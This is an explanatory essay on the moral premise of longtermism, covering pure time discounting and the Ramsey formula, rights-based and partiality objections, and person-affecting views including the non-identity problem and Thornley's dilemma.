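# Do Future People Matter as Much as Present People? The Moral Premise of Longtermism

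## What the claim says, and how strong it is

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. It grew partly out of effective altruism, a research field and social movement whose members look for the best ways to help others. The philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) brought it to a wide public. Its first premise is that future people matter morally. Future people are people not yet born, including those who will exist only if we act in certain ways. Hardly anyone disputes the weakest reading of this premise, but philosophers disagree about the stronger ones.

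The standard example comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Someone leaves broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood, and a hundred years later it wounds a child, who would have been unharmed if the person had buried the glass safely. Parfit thinks it makes no moral difference that the child does not exist yet when the glass is left. He simply assumes that we should reject the view that morality covers only people who can help or hurt us in return, which would exclude a child a century away. He also compares distance in time with distance in space. Someone who shoots an arrow into a distant wood and hits a stranger is guilty of gross negligence if they should have known that somebody might be there. It is no excuse that the stranger was far away or that the archer could not have identified them.

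So a harm is no less a harm if its victim is not yet born. By design, Parfit's example supports little beyond that. He presents it as a "Same People Choice", meaning that exactly the same people will ever live whatever we do. The child will be born in either case, and the glass makes that particular child worse off. The example therefore doesn't show whether it would be good for more children to exist, or bad for there to be none. It is also about doing harm, and most people think the duty not to injure strangers is stricter than the duty to benefit them. 80,000 Hours' *Longtermism*, an essay from a careers-advice organisation that MacAskill co-founded, partly addresses this second limitation by noting that a passer-by who had not dropped the glass would still have good reason to pick it up, though doing so requires almost no sacrifice.

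MacAskill's argument has three premises: "Future people count", there could be a great many of them, and "we can make their lives go better". 80,000 Hours gives the same argument at more length, saying that we should care how the lives of future individuals go, that the number of those individuals could be vast, and that we have an opportunity to affect how the long-run future goes. The second premise matters because even a modest concern for each person adds up to a large concern when there are enough people. The third matters because if we couldn't affect the future, our concern would give us nothing to do. The two versions differ on this third premise, since MacAskill speaks of making lives go better, while 80,000 Hours includes whether there will be anyone at all among the things we can affect.

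The argument is not valid as it stands. Plant (2023) points this out with a parody in a review titled *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*. Philosophers matter, there could be many of them, and we can make their lives go better, yet nobody would conclude that helping philosophers is a key moral priority. A longtermist can fairly answer that future people may outnumber everyone now alive, which philosophers never will. But this answer also assumes that benefits to separate people add up, and that work for the far future is better than other uses of the same money and effort.

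### Three claims in one phrase

"Future people count" can mean at least three things. Here, "welfare" means how well or badly a life goes for the one who lives it, as distinct from money or goods.

- (a) Future people matter to some degree.
- (b) Equal welfare counts equally whenever it occurs.
- (c) It is good that additional happy people exist.

Anyone who thinks the child's wound is a reason to bury the glass accepts (a). The objections to (a) are the reciprocity view and the thought that we cannot owe anything to someone who does not exist. People who press either objection have to explain why the wound is not a reason to bury the glass, and few others will want to agree with them.

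Claim (b) specifies how much future people matter, and it faces more serious opposition. Some economists apply pure time discounting, which gives a unit of welfare less weight solely because it comes later. They can accept (a) and care about the child's wound, but less than they would if it happened today.

Claim (c) differs from the other two because it is about whether to add people, not how to treat the people who will exist. Someone with a person-affecting view holds that, other things equal, there is no moral reason to create people merely because their lives would be good. They can still fully accept (a) and (b), because they can hold that everyone who will exist, at any date, counts as much as we do, but that leaving the world empty would wrong nobody. Accepting (c) doesn't commit someone to (b) either, since they could welcome additional happy lives and still discount them by date.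 The non-identity problem, the puzzle that many choices change who is born and so leave nobody worse off, contradicts none of the three claims. But it does undermine the simple picture of one act and one victim that makes the glass example so persuasive.

Human extinction would kill everyone alive, which is terrible on all these views. Claim (c) matters for the further loss of all the people who would have lived afterwards. Without (c), one would have to object to the empty future on some other ground, such as that we owe it to earlier generations to pass on what they built, an idea 80,000 Hours mentions. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, concede that on a person-affecting approach premature extinction is "in itself at worst neutral". They contrast it with a future in which artificial superintelligence locks in a bad state of affairs. In that case a large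 population exists whatever we do, and we affect only how well its members live. Most views that reject (c) still give us reason to prevent the lock-in.

### What longtermists assert

MacAskill's statement of the premise is weaker than many readers remember. He claims only that future people "matter significantly", and denies that their interests should always get the same weight as those of present people (p. 11). He gives two reasons for favouring the living, neither of which applies to people a thousand years away. We have special relationships with family, friends and fellow citizens, and we owe something in return to the many contemporaries whose work benefits us.

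This seems to conflict with his remark, two pages earlier, that harm is harm whenever it occurs. The two are consistent if how good or bad an outcome is can be separated from what a given person may do about it. A stranger's broken leg is as bad as my son's, but I may still drive my son to hospital first. On that reading, MacAskill accepts (b) as a claim about value but allows partiality in action. He compares people distant in time with people distant in space, so the equality he has in mind is among strangers.

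80,000 Hours endorses (b) more openly, writing that a person's happiness is worth the same amount no matter when it occurs. On (c), it is "inclined to reject" person-affecting views but is uncertain. Because many people hold such views, it thinks we should act as if we had somewhat greater obligations to those already alive. It also lists a strong moral preference for the present among the ways it might be wrong.

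Versions of longtermism differ in how much of this they need. Moderate longtermism, which MacAskill defends in the book, makes the long-term future one key priority among others. Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today. Greaves and MacAskill define it more precisely as the claim that, in the most important decisions people now face, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future and delivers much larger benefits there than in the near future. They define the far future as starting at some surprisingly distant date, say a hundred years after the decision.

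For the moderate version, (a) is enough, provided that "some degree" is not tiny. The strong version requires more. Greaves and MacAskill call a zero rate of pure time discounting "near-essential" and say that even a modest positive rate would defeat their argument. Partiality worries them much less. If each person alive today counted ten times as much as a person in the far future, a project whose far-future benefits were a thousand times as large as its best rival's benefits to people today would still be a hundred times better. A fixed multiple reduces the weight of far-future people only once, whereas a yearly discount reduces it further with every year that separates them from us. Strictly speaking, then, strong longtermism can survive without full equality between present and future people, so long as the weight of future people does not keep falling with their distance from us.

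### How controversial the premises are

MacAskill calls his three premises simple and not particularly controversial, but says that taking them seriously amounts to a moral revolution. In a review of *What We Owe The Future*, the Stockholm philosopher Krister Bykvist accepts that description of the premises but doubts the claim about a revolution, calling them "far from revolutionary". He points out that common-sense morality already treats time as irrelevant in itself, and that the Swedish constitution already directs public institutions to promote a good environment for present and future generations. Politicians often fail to act on such ideals, but in his view reminding people of that failure is not a moral revolution, because the ideals stay the same.

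If there is a revolution, Bykvist thinks it comes from two ideas that MacAskill adds later. The first is that under uncertainty we should maximise expected value, where the value of an outcome is the summed welfare of every generation in it. If this were our overall duty, people now alive would have to make huge sacrifices for a very small chance of an enormously happy or populous far future. But MacAskill keeps the common-sense permission to favour those near to us and the prohibition on violating rights for the greater good, and he denies that anyone must have children to add happiness to the world. Bykvist observes that this leaves it unclear how much more we ought to do for the future than we do now. The second idea is that people torn between moral principles should look for the best compromise by weighing what is at stake according to each. Because so many future lives are at stake,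 this weighing would seldom favour common sense.

The other idea, that preventing a sufficiently good life is a moral loss, is (c) or close to it. Bykvist objects that this does not follow from "future people count". Future people can count in the sense that we should consider those whose existence is not up to us and try to make them better off, and that we should avoid creating miserable lives. Someone who accepts both may still give no weight to creating good lives. When we help the needy or tax the rich, we assume that what matters is making things better or worse for somebody, and in Bykvist's view nobody is better off existing than they would have been if they had never existed. MacAskill defends (c) separately, in a chapter where he acknowledges that it is controversial. The word "uncontroversial" applies to (a), and a reader who accepts (a) in the first chapter has not yet accepted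 (c).

Plant questions even the first premise. People on the other side of the world exist whatever we do, while most people of the far future are hypothetical, since their existence depends on our choices. Plant agrees that if a particular person is going to exist, we should count them like a present person. But Plant says MacAskill needed the premise that hypothetical people count, which is much harder to accept. This objection goes further than Bykvist's, because it would leave (a) true but of almost no use. Parfit offers a partial answer. He thinks that when we cannot predict how an act will change who is born, we may ignore those changes and treat the case as if the same people would exist either way. That resolves the case of the glass in the wood, but it helps less with extinction, because there we can predict the effect on who exists.

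### Unequal rights

Bykvist and Plant both criticise (c), or the slide towards it. Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, argues against equality itself from within a morality of rights. Floris attributes to longtermists the premise that distant future people "matter morally no less than present people", and argues that this premise is false at present. The premise is stronger than what MacAskill asserts on page 11.

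Floris begins by granting future people rights now, which many rights theorists would not do. Suppose we can spend resources either on preventing the worst effects of climate change for people two thousand years from now or on trivial benefits for ourselves, and we choose the trivial benefits. Suppose also that a later generation solves the problem, so the distant people suffer nothing. Floris holds that we have still wronged them, because we ignored their claims when we decided, and that they must therefore have rights now. They have these rights as "expected persons", people who are sufficiently likely to exist. Floris argues that they need not exist now to have rights, since we can also respect the wishes of the dead for the sake of the dead.

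The case for inequality then runs in four steps:

1. Present people have moral status as moral persons, whereas distant future people have it, for now, only as expected persons.
2. Moral personhood is the more valuable property, because it is the source of the value of expected personhood.
3. Moral personhood therefore confers a higher status.
4. So present people now have a higher moral status than distant future people.

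Floris's second step relies on the general principle that if one thing is valuable only for the sake of another, the other is more valuable. For example, the opportunity to educate a deprived community matters because of the education, so the education matters more. Future people have a lower status today but will be our full equals once they exist, so this is not a form of time discounting.

The first step is the easiest to dispute. Leaving the glass is wrong because of the injury to a child who will by then be a moral person like any other. The probability that such a child will exist is our evidence about the victim, and it seems odd to base the victim's moral standing on it. Floris comes close to granting this when discussing the dead, by identifying the source of our obligations as "moral personhood – whether past or expected".

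The education example has a similar weakness. An opportunity is worth less than the outcome it offers largely because it may not succeed. If success were certain, it is hard to see what difference would remain, and by the same reasoning a person certain to be born would have the same status as a person who already exists. Floris leaves open whether expected personhood comes in degrees. If it does, the view moves closer to the ordinary allowance for uncertainty that believers in (b) already make. If it instead depends on passing a threshold, a child certain to be born next month ranks below one born yesterday, which is also an unattractive result.

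If the four steps do hold, future people have lower status, but their interests can still outweigh ours. Most people who rank humans above animals still think it worse to inflict great pain on an animal than slight pain on a human. Similarly, protecting future people from climate disaster outweighs trivial benefits to us, so moderate longtermism stands. Floris then changes the example so that the resources would instead feed present people who cannot meet their basic nutritional needs. If the interests on the two sides are equally weighty, the present people should have priority because of their higher status, and Floris concludes that strong longtermism is false.

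To exclude strong longtermism, Floris would have to add that the claims of many people do not combine into a weightier claim. Strong longtermists say that in the most important decisions far more is at stake for the future than for the present, because so many more people stand to gain. A rule for breaking ties in favour of the living does not affect that argument, and neither does any fixed difference in status, for the same reason that partiality does not.

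Some rights theorists believe that. Greaves and MacAskill reply that it proves too much, because a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could make only a tiny difference to any other particular person's prospects, yet may still have had a duty to fight. However, they admit in a footnote that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people. The hungry people in Floris's altered case could be such people, and that case gives a defender of rights the best ground for refusing to decide by numbers.

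## Does distance in time make a person matter less?

Claim (b), that equal welfare counts equally whenever it occurs, seems to conflict with a common government practice. When officials compare the cost of a sea wall with the flood damage it will prevent in eighty years, they reduce the value of that damage by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. Economists call this percentage the social discount rate. Only one of the reasons for discounting concerns how much future people matter, and a formula from 1928 separates it from the others.

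### The Ramsey formula

The formula comes from the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate. Mogensen (2019), in *‘The only ethical argument for positive δ’?*, describes it as the lowest riskless return a project must earn to justify cutting today's consumption to pay for it. The other symbols are:

- g, the yearly growth of consumption, which includes leisure, health and the environment as well as goods.
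- η (eta), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone twice as rich. If η is 2, it does a quarter as much.
- δ (delta), the rate of pure time discounting, which is the percentage by which the weight of welfare itself falls each year.

Only δ conflicts with (b). If δ is zero, η is 1 and consumption per person grows by 2% a year, the formula gives a discount rate of 2%. After a century, people are about 7.2 times as rich, so £1,000 does them as much good as £138 does us. A planner who cares equally about everyone should therefore give £200 to people now rather than £1,000 to people in a hundred years. If consumption instead shrank by 1% a year, the rate would be −1%, and £1,000 in a hundred years would do as much good as about £2,700 today.

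Investment returns give a separate reason to discount money. At a 2% return, £138 grows to about £1,000 in a century, so leaving £1,000 to someone living then requires setting aside only £138 now. But a broken leg in a hundred years will hurt as much as one today, and we can't invest the pain we avoid now to prevent more pain later.

In a famous dispute about climate change, the economists William Nordhaus and Nicholas Stern disagreed about the size of δ, which Nordhaus set at 1.5% and Stern at 0.1%. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) gives their overall discount rates as 4.5% and 1.4%. At those rates, £1 million of damage a century from now is worth about £12,000 today for Nordhaus and £249,000 for Stern. The difference in δ accounts for 1.4 of the 3.1 percentage points between their overall rates.

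Stern's 0.1% stands for the yearly chance that humanity goes extinct, leaving nobody to benefit, so it isn't really pure time discounting. If we learned that people would certainly be alive in a thousand years, Stern would have no reason to keep the 0.1% for that period, but a believer in pure time discounting would keep δ the same. With a yearly risk of 0.1%, humanity has about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. That is a reason to multiply a benefit at that date by 0.37, but each person who exists then still counts in full. From here on, δ means only the pure rate.

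### What a positive δ implies

A yearly discount compounds. The table shows how many people suffering at a later date would, under the discount, equal one person suffering the same amount now.

| δ | In 100 years | In 500 years | In 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.6 | 12 | 147 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 145 | 21,000 |
| 1.5% | 4.4 | 1,710 | 2.9 million |
| 3% | 19 | 2.6 million | 6.9 trillion |

These figures come from dividing by one plus the discount rate (1.03 at 3%) for each year of delay. Multiplying by 0.97 each year instead would change the last cell from 7 trillion to about 17 trillion. Either number is hundreds of times the world's present population, so someone in 1026 who discounted at 3% would have judged one person's suffering then to matter more than the same suffering for everybody alive today.

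Parfit gives a similar example in *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983), saying that at a 5% discount rate, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. The correct figure is about 300 million if value is divided by 1.05 each year, or 800 million if it is cut by 5% each year, but the conclusion is still hard to accept. Very low rates lead to the same problem over longer periods. Riedener calculates in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation* that if each year's welfare counts for 99.99% as much as the previous year's, our interests are more than 10^43 times as important as those of people in a million years.

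### What economists and philosophers say about δ

In 2014, Drupp and colleagues surveyed 627 economists who had written about discounting in leading journals since 2000. Of the 197 who sent usable replies, 180 gave a value for δ. The most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%. About 38% chose a figure between zero and 0.1%, and the highest answer was 8%. At the median rate, one person today counts for as much as 147 people living a thousand years from now, and at the mean rate, for as much as about 56,000.

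Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023) put the same questions to philosophers in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*. They found 46 philosophers with relevant expertise, of whom 29 took part and only 14 gave a value for δ. These 14 gave significantly lower values than the economists. An earlier version of the study, *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, reports that the philosophers' median value was zero and their mean was 0.9%, raised by a few high answers. Among the philosophers, 64% chose zero, compared with 25% of the economists.

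Fourteen people are a small sample, and many of the other philosophers disliked the whole framework. The positive answers also overstate support for pure discounting, because respondents most often justified them by the risk of extinction. One economist, for instance, proposed 0.2% to reflect "some catastrophic risk". The two professions barely differed on the overall discount rate, which includes growth, with a mean of 2.27% in each. People can thus agree on how to discount money while disagreeing about δ.

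### Parfit's six arguments

Parfit considers and rejects six arguments for a social discount rate. He usually replies that the argument identifies something that matters morally but is only roughly correlated with time. We should therefore account for that thing directly, because a yearly percentage will sometimes get it wrong.

If most voters care less about the distant future, a democratic government that ignores their preference seems paternalistic. Parfit answers that whether a government should override its voters is a different question from whether the voters are right. A majority might want an aggressive war and care nothing about the foreigners it would kill, but their indifference wouldn't show that those deaths don't matter.

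Many economists similarly appeal to the preferences people reveal when they save and borrow. This gives some reason to let people now alive decide, since they will pay for the policy. But saving and borrowing mostly show how people weigh their own consumption now against their own later. These choices show little about how anyone weighs the interests of a stranger in the year 3000, who cannot vote or buy anything today.

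When researchers ask people directly about strangers, the answers depend on the wording. *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* (Lloyd 2021) revisits a 2003 survey by Shane Frederick, in which 64% of respondents said that a death from pollution in a hundred years was as bad as one next year. But when Frederick asked how many lives a programme would have to save in a hundred years to be as good as saving 100 this year, the median answer was 324, which implies an annual discount rate (δ) of about 1.2%. Frederick suspected that asking for such a number leads people to think later lives should count for less.

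Predictions about the distant future are more often wrong, and Parfit agrees that we should give less weight to deaths that are less likely to happen. For example, someone may have invented a treatment for radiation sickness by 2400, which would make deaths from radiation less likely. But this affects how many people we should expect to die, not how much each death matters if it occurs. Uncertainty also doesn't grow by a steady percentage each year. Some predictions become more likely to be true with time, such as the prediction that a buried waste container will have corroded.

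The opportunity-cost argument for discounting applies to returns that can be reinvested if they arrive early, but not to benefits that people simply enjoy. If we build an airport over beautiful countryside, people lose the enjoyment of that countryside every year, and nobody could have invested next year's enjoyment to produce more in twenty years. Parfit also discusses a policy that will cause genetic deformities. If we intend to compensate the victims, later cases cost less because we can invest a smaller sum now. But that saving is irrelevant if we won't pay the compensation, and a discount rate makes this easy to forget.

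If later generations are better off, extra money does them less good, and we may also think that benefits to the better off matter less. The Ramsey formula accounts for both considerations in the term ηg. Neither is a reason to discount harms to future people who turn out to be poorer than we are.

One argument for discounting is that without it, a small benefit that continues for long enough could justify almost any sacrifice today. According to Mogensen, the economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that, on certain assumptions, setting δ (the rate of pure time preference) to zero would require people to save at least two thirds of their income. Parfit replies that our actual belief is that there is a limit to what any generation must give up, so we should apply that limit instead of a discount rate. If preventing a minor catastrophe soon and preventing a major one later required the same sacrifice,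 and we could do only one, discounting could still lead us to let the major catastrophe happen.

According to the argument from special relations, we may give priority to our children and, to a lesser degree, to our grandchildren. Parfit takes this argument more seriously than the others, and later defenders of discounting have developed it furthest.

Parfit ends by pointing out that distance in space correlates with most of the same things. Our families and fellow citizens tend to live nearer to us than strangers do, yet nobody proposes discounting people's interests by a percentage "per yard". At 1% per yard, one person beside us would count for more than 40 million people a mile away.

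### Infinite futures

Some economists want a positive δ because it can make the total welfare of an endless future finite. Suppose humanity lasts for ever, and one policy produces one unit of welfare every year while another produces two. The second is clearly better, but if δ is zero, both totals are infinite and we can't rank them by ordinary arithmetic. If δ is 3%, the totals are about 34 and 69.

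In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) proposes changing the arithmetic rather than our values. He uses the hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include infinite numbers of different sizes, and identifies each endless sum with its sequence of running totals. The sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … has the running totals 1, 2, 3, …, and Ord calls this infinite number ω. The sum 2 + 2 + 2 + … equals 2ω, exactly twice as much. If two generations swap their levels of welfare, the total stays the same, because the running totals agree from the later generation onwards.

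Ord accepts that this method leaves some sums undecided, such as 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, whose running totals swing ever further in both directions. The order of events can still matter. A stream of welfare that runs 1, 0, 1, 0, … comes to about half of ω, but rearranging the same ones and zeros as 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, … gives about two thirds of ω.

Even if Ord's method failed, the problem of infinite totals would be a weak argument for discounting at 1% or 3%, because any δ above zero makes both totals in the example finite. A constant risk of extinction also makes the expected totals finite, without counting anyone's welfare for less. If that risk is 0.1% a year, one unit of welfare per year has an expected total of about a thousand units.

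### Partiality to those nearer to us

Parfit objects that a discount rate based on kinship would not apply to grave harms. If the United States resumed nuclear tests in the atmosphere and expected the fallout to kill several people, it should not move the tests to the Indian Ocean so that the victims would be foreigners. He adds that such a discount should level off. Perhaps we may favour our children over our grandchildren, but it is hard to believe that we should favour the fifteenth generation over the sixteenth.

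Mogensen defends discounting for kinship against both objections. Philosophers often argue that a person's date of birth can't lower their moral status. Mogensen replies that partiality doesn't require it to, since someone can care most about their spouse without thinking that other people have a lower status. Mogensen's view differs on this point from Floris's argument about rights.

Mogensen points out that special relations do seem to matter when the harm is grave. Many people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but not if the one is their own child. Mogensen adds that the non-identity problem makes it hard to say whom a climate policy harms. The trolley case shows that we have an especially strong duty not to kill our own children, but it doesn't show that we may kill strangers more lightly, and few people would accept moving the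 nuclear tests.

Mogensen agrees that the discount must level off, but denies that this is a defect. Economists usually want δ to be constant because a falling rate makes plans inconsistent. A government might prefer one policy for 2100 now and another when 2100 arrives, without having learned anything new. This might be irrational in a single person, but the citizens of 2100 will be different people with different grandchildren, so there is no reason they should share our preferences.

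The levelling off sharply limits how much we can discount future people. Kinship gives our relatives extra weight on top of what we owe to any stranger, so even our most distant descendants should never count for less than a stranger alive today. As the table shows, a δ of 1.5% makes one of us count for as much as 1,710 people living 500 years from now. Kinship could justify this only if we also valued one of us above 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen considers excessive. Mogensen suggests that a future person should never count for less than about 1/500 as much as one of us.

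People in rich countries are not related to poor foreigners, whether present or future, so kinship also seems to give them no reason to favour those alive today. Mogensen responds by considering everyone now alive as a group. Imagine that two mothers see three people drowning, one child of each mother and a stranger, and can save two of them only by working together. Neither mother has any special reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger, but together they have most reason to save the two children. In the same way, present people together might have reason to favour the next generation, because it consists of their children. Mogensen leaves open exactly how individuals' reasons combine into the group's reasons.

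Even if they do, the resulting discount levels off near a fixed multiple, which a large enough future population can still outweigh. Mogensen accepts this and concludes that we may have to make very large sacrifices for later generations.

### Nearness in time itself

Lloyd defends the bolder view that nearness in time always strengthens some duties, including the duty to save lives. In one case, a woman will spend the rest of her life in a bunker with two missiles. One will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days, and the other a town of 6,000 in seventy years. She can disable only one. Many people have told Lloyd that the woman should save the 5,000.

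That judgement requires very little discounting, since a δ of about 0.26% is enough to make the two towns equal. People may also find it hard to ignore the possibility that somebody else might deal with the second missile over seventy years, even though the example rules this out.

Lloyd also tries to explain why nearness in time should matter. At any moment, a person can have a duty to influence only the set of events they can still affect. The woman in the bunker shares nearly all of her set with the people of the first town five days from now. She shares less of it with the people of the second town, who by the time they are attacked will be unable to affect the previous seventy years. Lloyd suggests that sharing these responsibilities creates a special obligation, somewhat as friendship does. This would not commit us to discounting people for their distance in space. Two people in danger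 at the same future moment, one nearby and one far away, share equally large parts of our set, so our duties to save them are equally strong.

This argument covers only people who can have duties. Animals, and presumably babies, have no such set of events, so nearness gives us no stronger reason to save them. Riedener offers a more direct objection to the idea that time matters in itself. If the whole universe were going to freeze at midnight for a thousand years and then carry on without anyone noticing, we would have no less reason today to buy a present for a partner's birthday tomorrow. Lloyd could answer that nobody has any responsibilities during a frozen millennium, but then the number of years matters only as a sign of what happens in the time between us and the people we might help.

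Lloyd also rejects constant discounting, because it implies that at some distance a billion deaths matter less than one death today. Lloyd instead lets the weight of future people fall towards a minimum above zero, but thinks this minimum could well be less than 1/500 of a present person's weight, low enough to reverse some longtermist comparisons. On one set of estimates, giving $3,500 to a malaria charity saves one life now, while spending the same sum on preventing extinction from engineered diseases adds 500 expected future lives. With a minimum below about 1/500, the malaria charity is the better use of the money. If the same sum added a million expected future lives, the minimum would have to be below about one in a million for the malaria charity to be better.

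### Authenticity and meaning

Riedener thinks that arguments from kinship, gratitude and friendship all fail to defeat strong longtermism because they still give the far future too much weight. We owe a good deal even to complete strangers, and helping a quadrillion of them would outweigh almost anything else. Riedener therefore looks for reasons to care less about people in the far future than about strangers alive today.

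Riedener argues that authenticity gives us a reason to care less about people in the far future. He describes a Zen teacher who praises clarity of mind to her students but has never experienced it herself. Her devotion is somewhat inauthentic because she doesn't appreciate the good she is devoted to. Riedener assumes that life in a million years will contain forms of art, friendship and virtue that we can't imagine. If so, we can't appreciate what will make those lives good, and we can promote their welfare only in the abstract.

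The other reason concerns what gives our own lives meaning. In one example, a sperm donor first meets his daughter when she is fifty, after her mother has brought her up with great care. The daughter's good life adds more meaning to her mother's life than to the donor's, because so much of it reflects the mother's own concerns and character. Our relationship to people in the far future is roughly like the donor's to his daughter. We may help bring them into existence, but what makes their lives good will owe almost nothing to us in particular.

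Both reasons depend on how unfamiliar future lives are and how indirectly we affect them, and only contingently on time. Riedener grants that we could care authentically about the far future if pleasure were all that made a life good, or if people then lived much as we do. Pain is a problem for the argument from authenticity even if neither condition holds, because we understand why it would be good to spare someone agony in a million years.

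It is also unclear how much weight such reasons should have. A surgeon may find a patient's religion and music incomprehensible, but this hardly weakens the surgeon's reason to save the patient's life. At most, authenticity and meaning give us reasons to prefer some ways of helping to others. They do not count against (b) as a claim about the value of the lives we could help. Riedener limits the conclusion to the strongest versions of longtermism and allows that we should plausibly do much more for the far future than we do now.

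## Is it good that more people come to exist?

Claim (c), that it is good that additional happy people exist, needs its own defence because someone can give full weight to every person who will ever live and still see nothing wrong with there being fewer of them. The philosopher Jan Narveson expressed the opposing attitude in 1973, writing that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". This attitude is the core of the person-affecting view. On an impersonal view, by contrast, an outcome can be better because it contains more good lives, even if it is better for nobody in particular.

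Thornley (2024), in *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, explains why intuitions divide. If we decline to create someone who would have been happy, nobody is worse off, so the choice seems to have no victim. Yet that person's life could have contained the joy, knowledge and love that make our own lives valuable. Everyday practice seems to favour Narveson's view. Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, quotes the philosopher John Broome's observation that when we judge what safer roads are worth, we routinely ignore the welfare of the descendants of the people we save, even though it will far exceed the welfare of the people themselves.

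### Whose welfare counts

On the strictest person-affecting view, only people alive now count. 80,000 Hours describes the person-affecting view roughly this way and points out that it would have given twentieth-century policymakers little reason to limit carbon emissions that would harm only people born decades later.

A less strict version gives full weight to everyone who will exist whatever we do, including the child who steps on Parfit's broken glass. But both versions have trouble with miserable lives. If we could create a child whose whole life would be agony, neither version would count that agony as a reason not to, because the child is not alive now and will exist only if we choose.

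Most defenders of Narveson's slogan therefore accept an asymmetry. As Frick states it, we have a strong moral reason not to create a life that would foreseeably not be worth living, but no moral reason to create a life just because it would be worth living. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer (2024) illustrates this with two buttons. One creates Eve, who would have sixty years of happiness and no suffering, and the other creates Zeke, who would have sixty years of suffering and no happiness. Zeke could complain if we pressed his button, but no one could complain if we didn't press Eve's, because she would never exist.

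Only the strictest person-affecting view ignores all future people. People who accept the asymmetry take account of how life goes for anyone we bring into existence, and deny only that a happy life is a reason to create the person who would live it. There are also moderate positions, such as one Frick mentions, on which we have a reason to create happy people, but a much weaker one than our reason to give the same benefit to someone who already exists.

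### The non-identity problem

80,000 Hours imagines a society choosing how to store its nuclear waste. The cheap method will fail in 200 years and expose 10 million people to radiation that makes them sick and greatly shortens their lives. The safe method will never hurt anyone, but people alive today would have to pay slightly higher taxes.

Suppose the taxes alter people's behaviour just enough to change when some of them conceive. A different sperm then fertilises the egg, and a different child is born, who later has different children. After 200 years, plausibly nobody alive under one policy would have existed under the other. The 10 million victims would then never have existed under safe storage, so if their shortened lives are still worth living, the cheap method has made none of them worse off.

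Almost everyone thinks the society should still choose the safe method. The problem is to explain why, if we also accept two principles that make Narveson's slogan attractive:

- One outcome can't be better than another unless it is better for somebody.
- Existing can't be better for a person than never existing.

Together they imply that creating happy people doesn't make the world better. But they also imply that safe storage is no better for people in 200 years, because the healthy people would otherwise never have existed. The version that includes everyone who will exist whatever we do has the same problem, because if most policies change who is born, hardly anyone alive two centuries from now belongs to that group.

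Thornley reduces the problem to a choice between creating Amy, whose life would be barely good (welfare level 1), and creating Bobby, whose life would be wonderful (level 100). On a narrow person-affecting view, we may create either. On a wide view, we may create nobody if that is an option, but if we must create one of them, we must create Bobby. Choosing the cheap storage is therefore wrong on a wide view. On a narrow view, the sickness of 10 million people is no objection to that choice, because they would not exist without it.

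A growing number of philosophers, including David Boonin, accept the narrow answer. But *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living* (2023) argues that Boonin's reasoning would also permit us to create someone whose life is not worth living instead of someone whose life is well worth living.

Pummer tries to keep a narrow view and still require the safe method. Even a person with a good life can complain about the suffering in it, so suffering is always a reason not to create a life. Happiness never requires us to create a life, but it can make creating one permissible, so Pummer's view doesn't forbid having ordinary children. The victims of the radiation would suffer more than the healthy people who could have lived instead, so we must choose the safe method. This explanation depends on the suffering, and Pummer would need a different one if the radiation shortened lives painlessly.

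### Can extra lives be neutral?

Another objection starts from a choice between having no child, a child with a barely good life and a child with an excellent life. 80,000 Hours uses the two possible children to argue against neutrality. With the step about having no child spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Creating the child with the barely good life is neither better nor worse than creating nobody.
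2. Creating the child with the excellent life is also neither better nor worse than creating nobody.
3. So both options are exactly as good as creating nobody, and therefore as good as each other.
4. But it is clearly better to create the excellent life.

The third step is the weak point, because "neither better nor worse" need not mean "equally good". A career in music may be neither better nor worse than a career in law, and that may still be true after the law firm raises its salary offer by £500. If the two careers had been equal, the extra £500 would have made law better. Existence and non-existence might be hard to compare in the same way. If so, the excellent life could be better than the barely good one even though neither is better than no life at all.

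The philosopher Tomi Francis offers a harder case, which Thornley presents in the forum post *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* (EJT 2024). A hundred people already exist, and we can create ten billion more. The numbers are welfare levels.

| Outcome | The 100 existing people | The 10 billion extra people |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | never exist |
| B | 41 | 41 |
| C | 40 | 100 |

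B seems better than A, since the hundred gain and the extra people all have good lives. C seems better than B, since a hundred people lose one unit each and ten billion gain 59. So C is better than A. The only difference between A and C is that C has ten billion extra happy people.

Someone who thinks that extra lives are incomparable with no lives can deny that B is better than A. But then adding people, which was supposed to be neutral, stops a clear benefit to the hundred from making B better. Another reply is that B is better than A only when C is unavailable, because choosing B when we could have chosen C is unjust to the ten billion. Thornley finds this unconvincing, since they have good lives in B and the same welfare as everyone else. It would be strange to protect them from that injustice by choosing A, where they never exist.

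### Thornley's dilemma

Both arguments are about which outcomes are better. A defender of Narveson can avoid them by making a claim only about duty: other things equal, we are permitted but not required to create happy people. Thornley's dilemma challenges this claim.

Against narrow views, Thornley uses a case called Expanded Non-Identity. We can create Amy alone at level 1, Bobby alone at level 100, or both of them at level 10. On a narrow view, we could choose either Amy alone or Bobby alone when those were the only options. Adding the option of creating both leads to trouble whatever the defender says:

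- If we may still create Amy alone, we may leave her at 1 when she could have had 10, although the alternative would also have given Bobby a good life.
- If we may create both, we may reduce Bobby from 100 to 10 merely to add a mediocre life. The same would be true if Bobby could have had a million.
- If we may create only Bobby, an option that is itself wrong has made it wrong to create Amy alone, which was permissible before.

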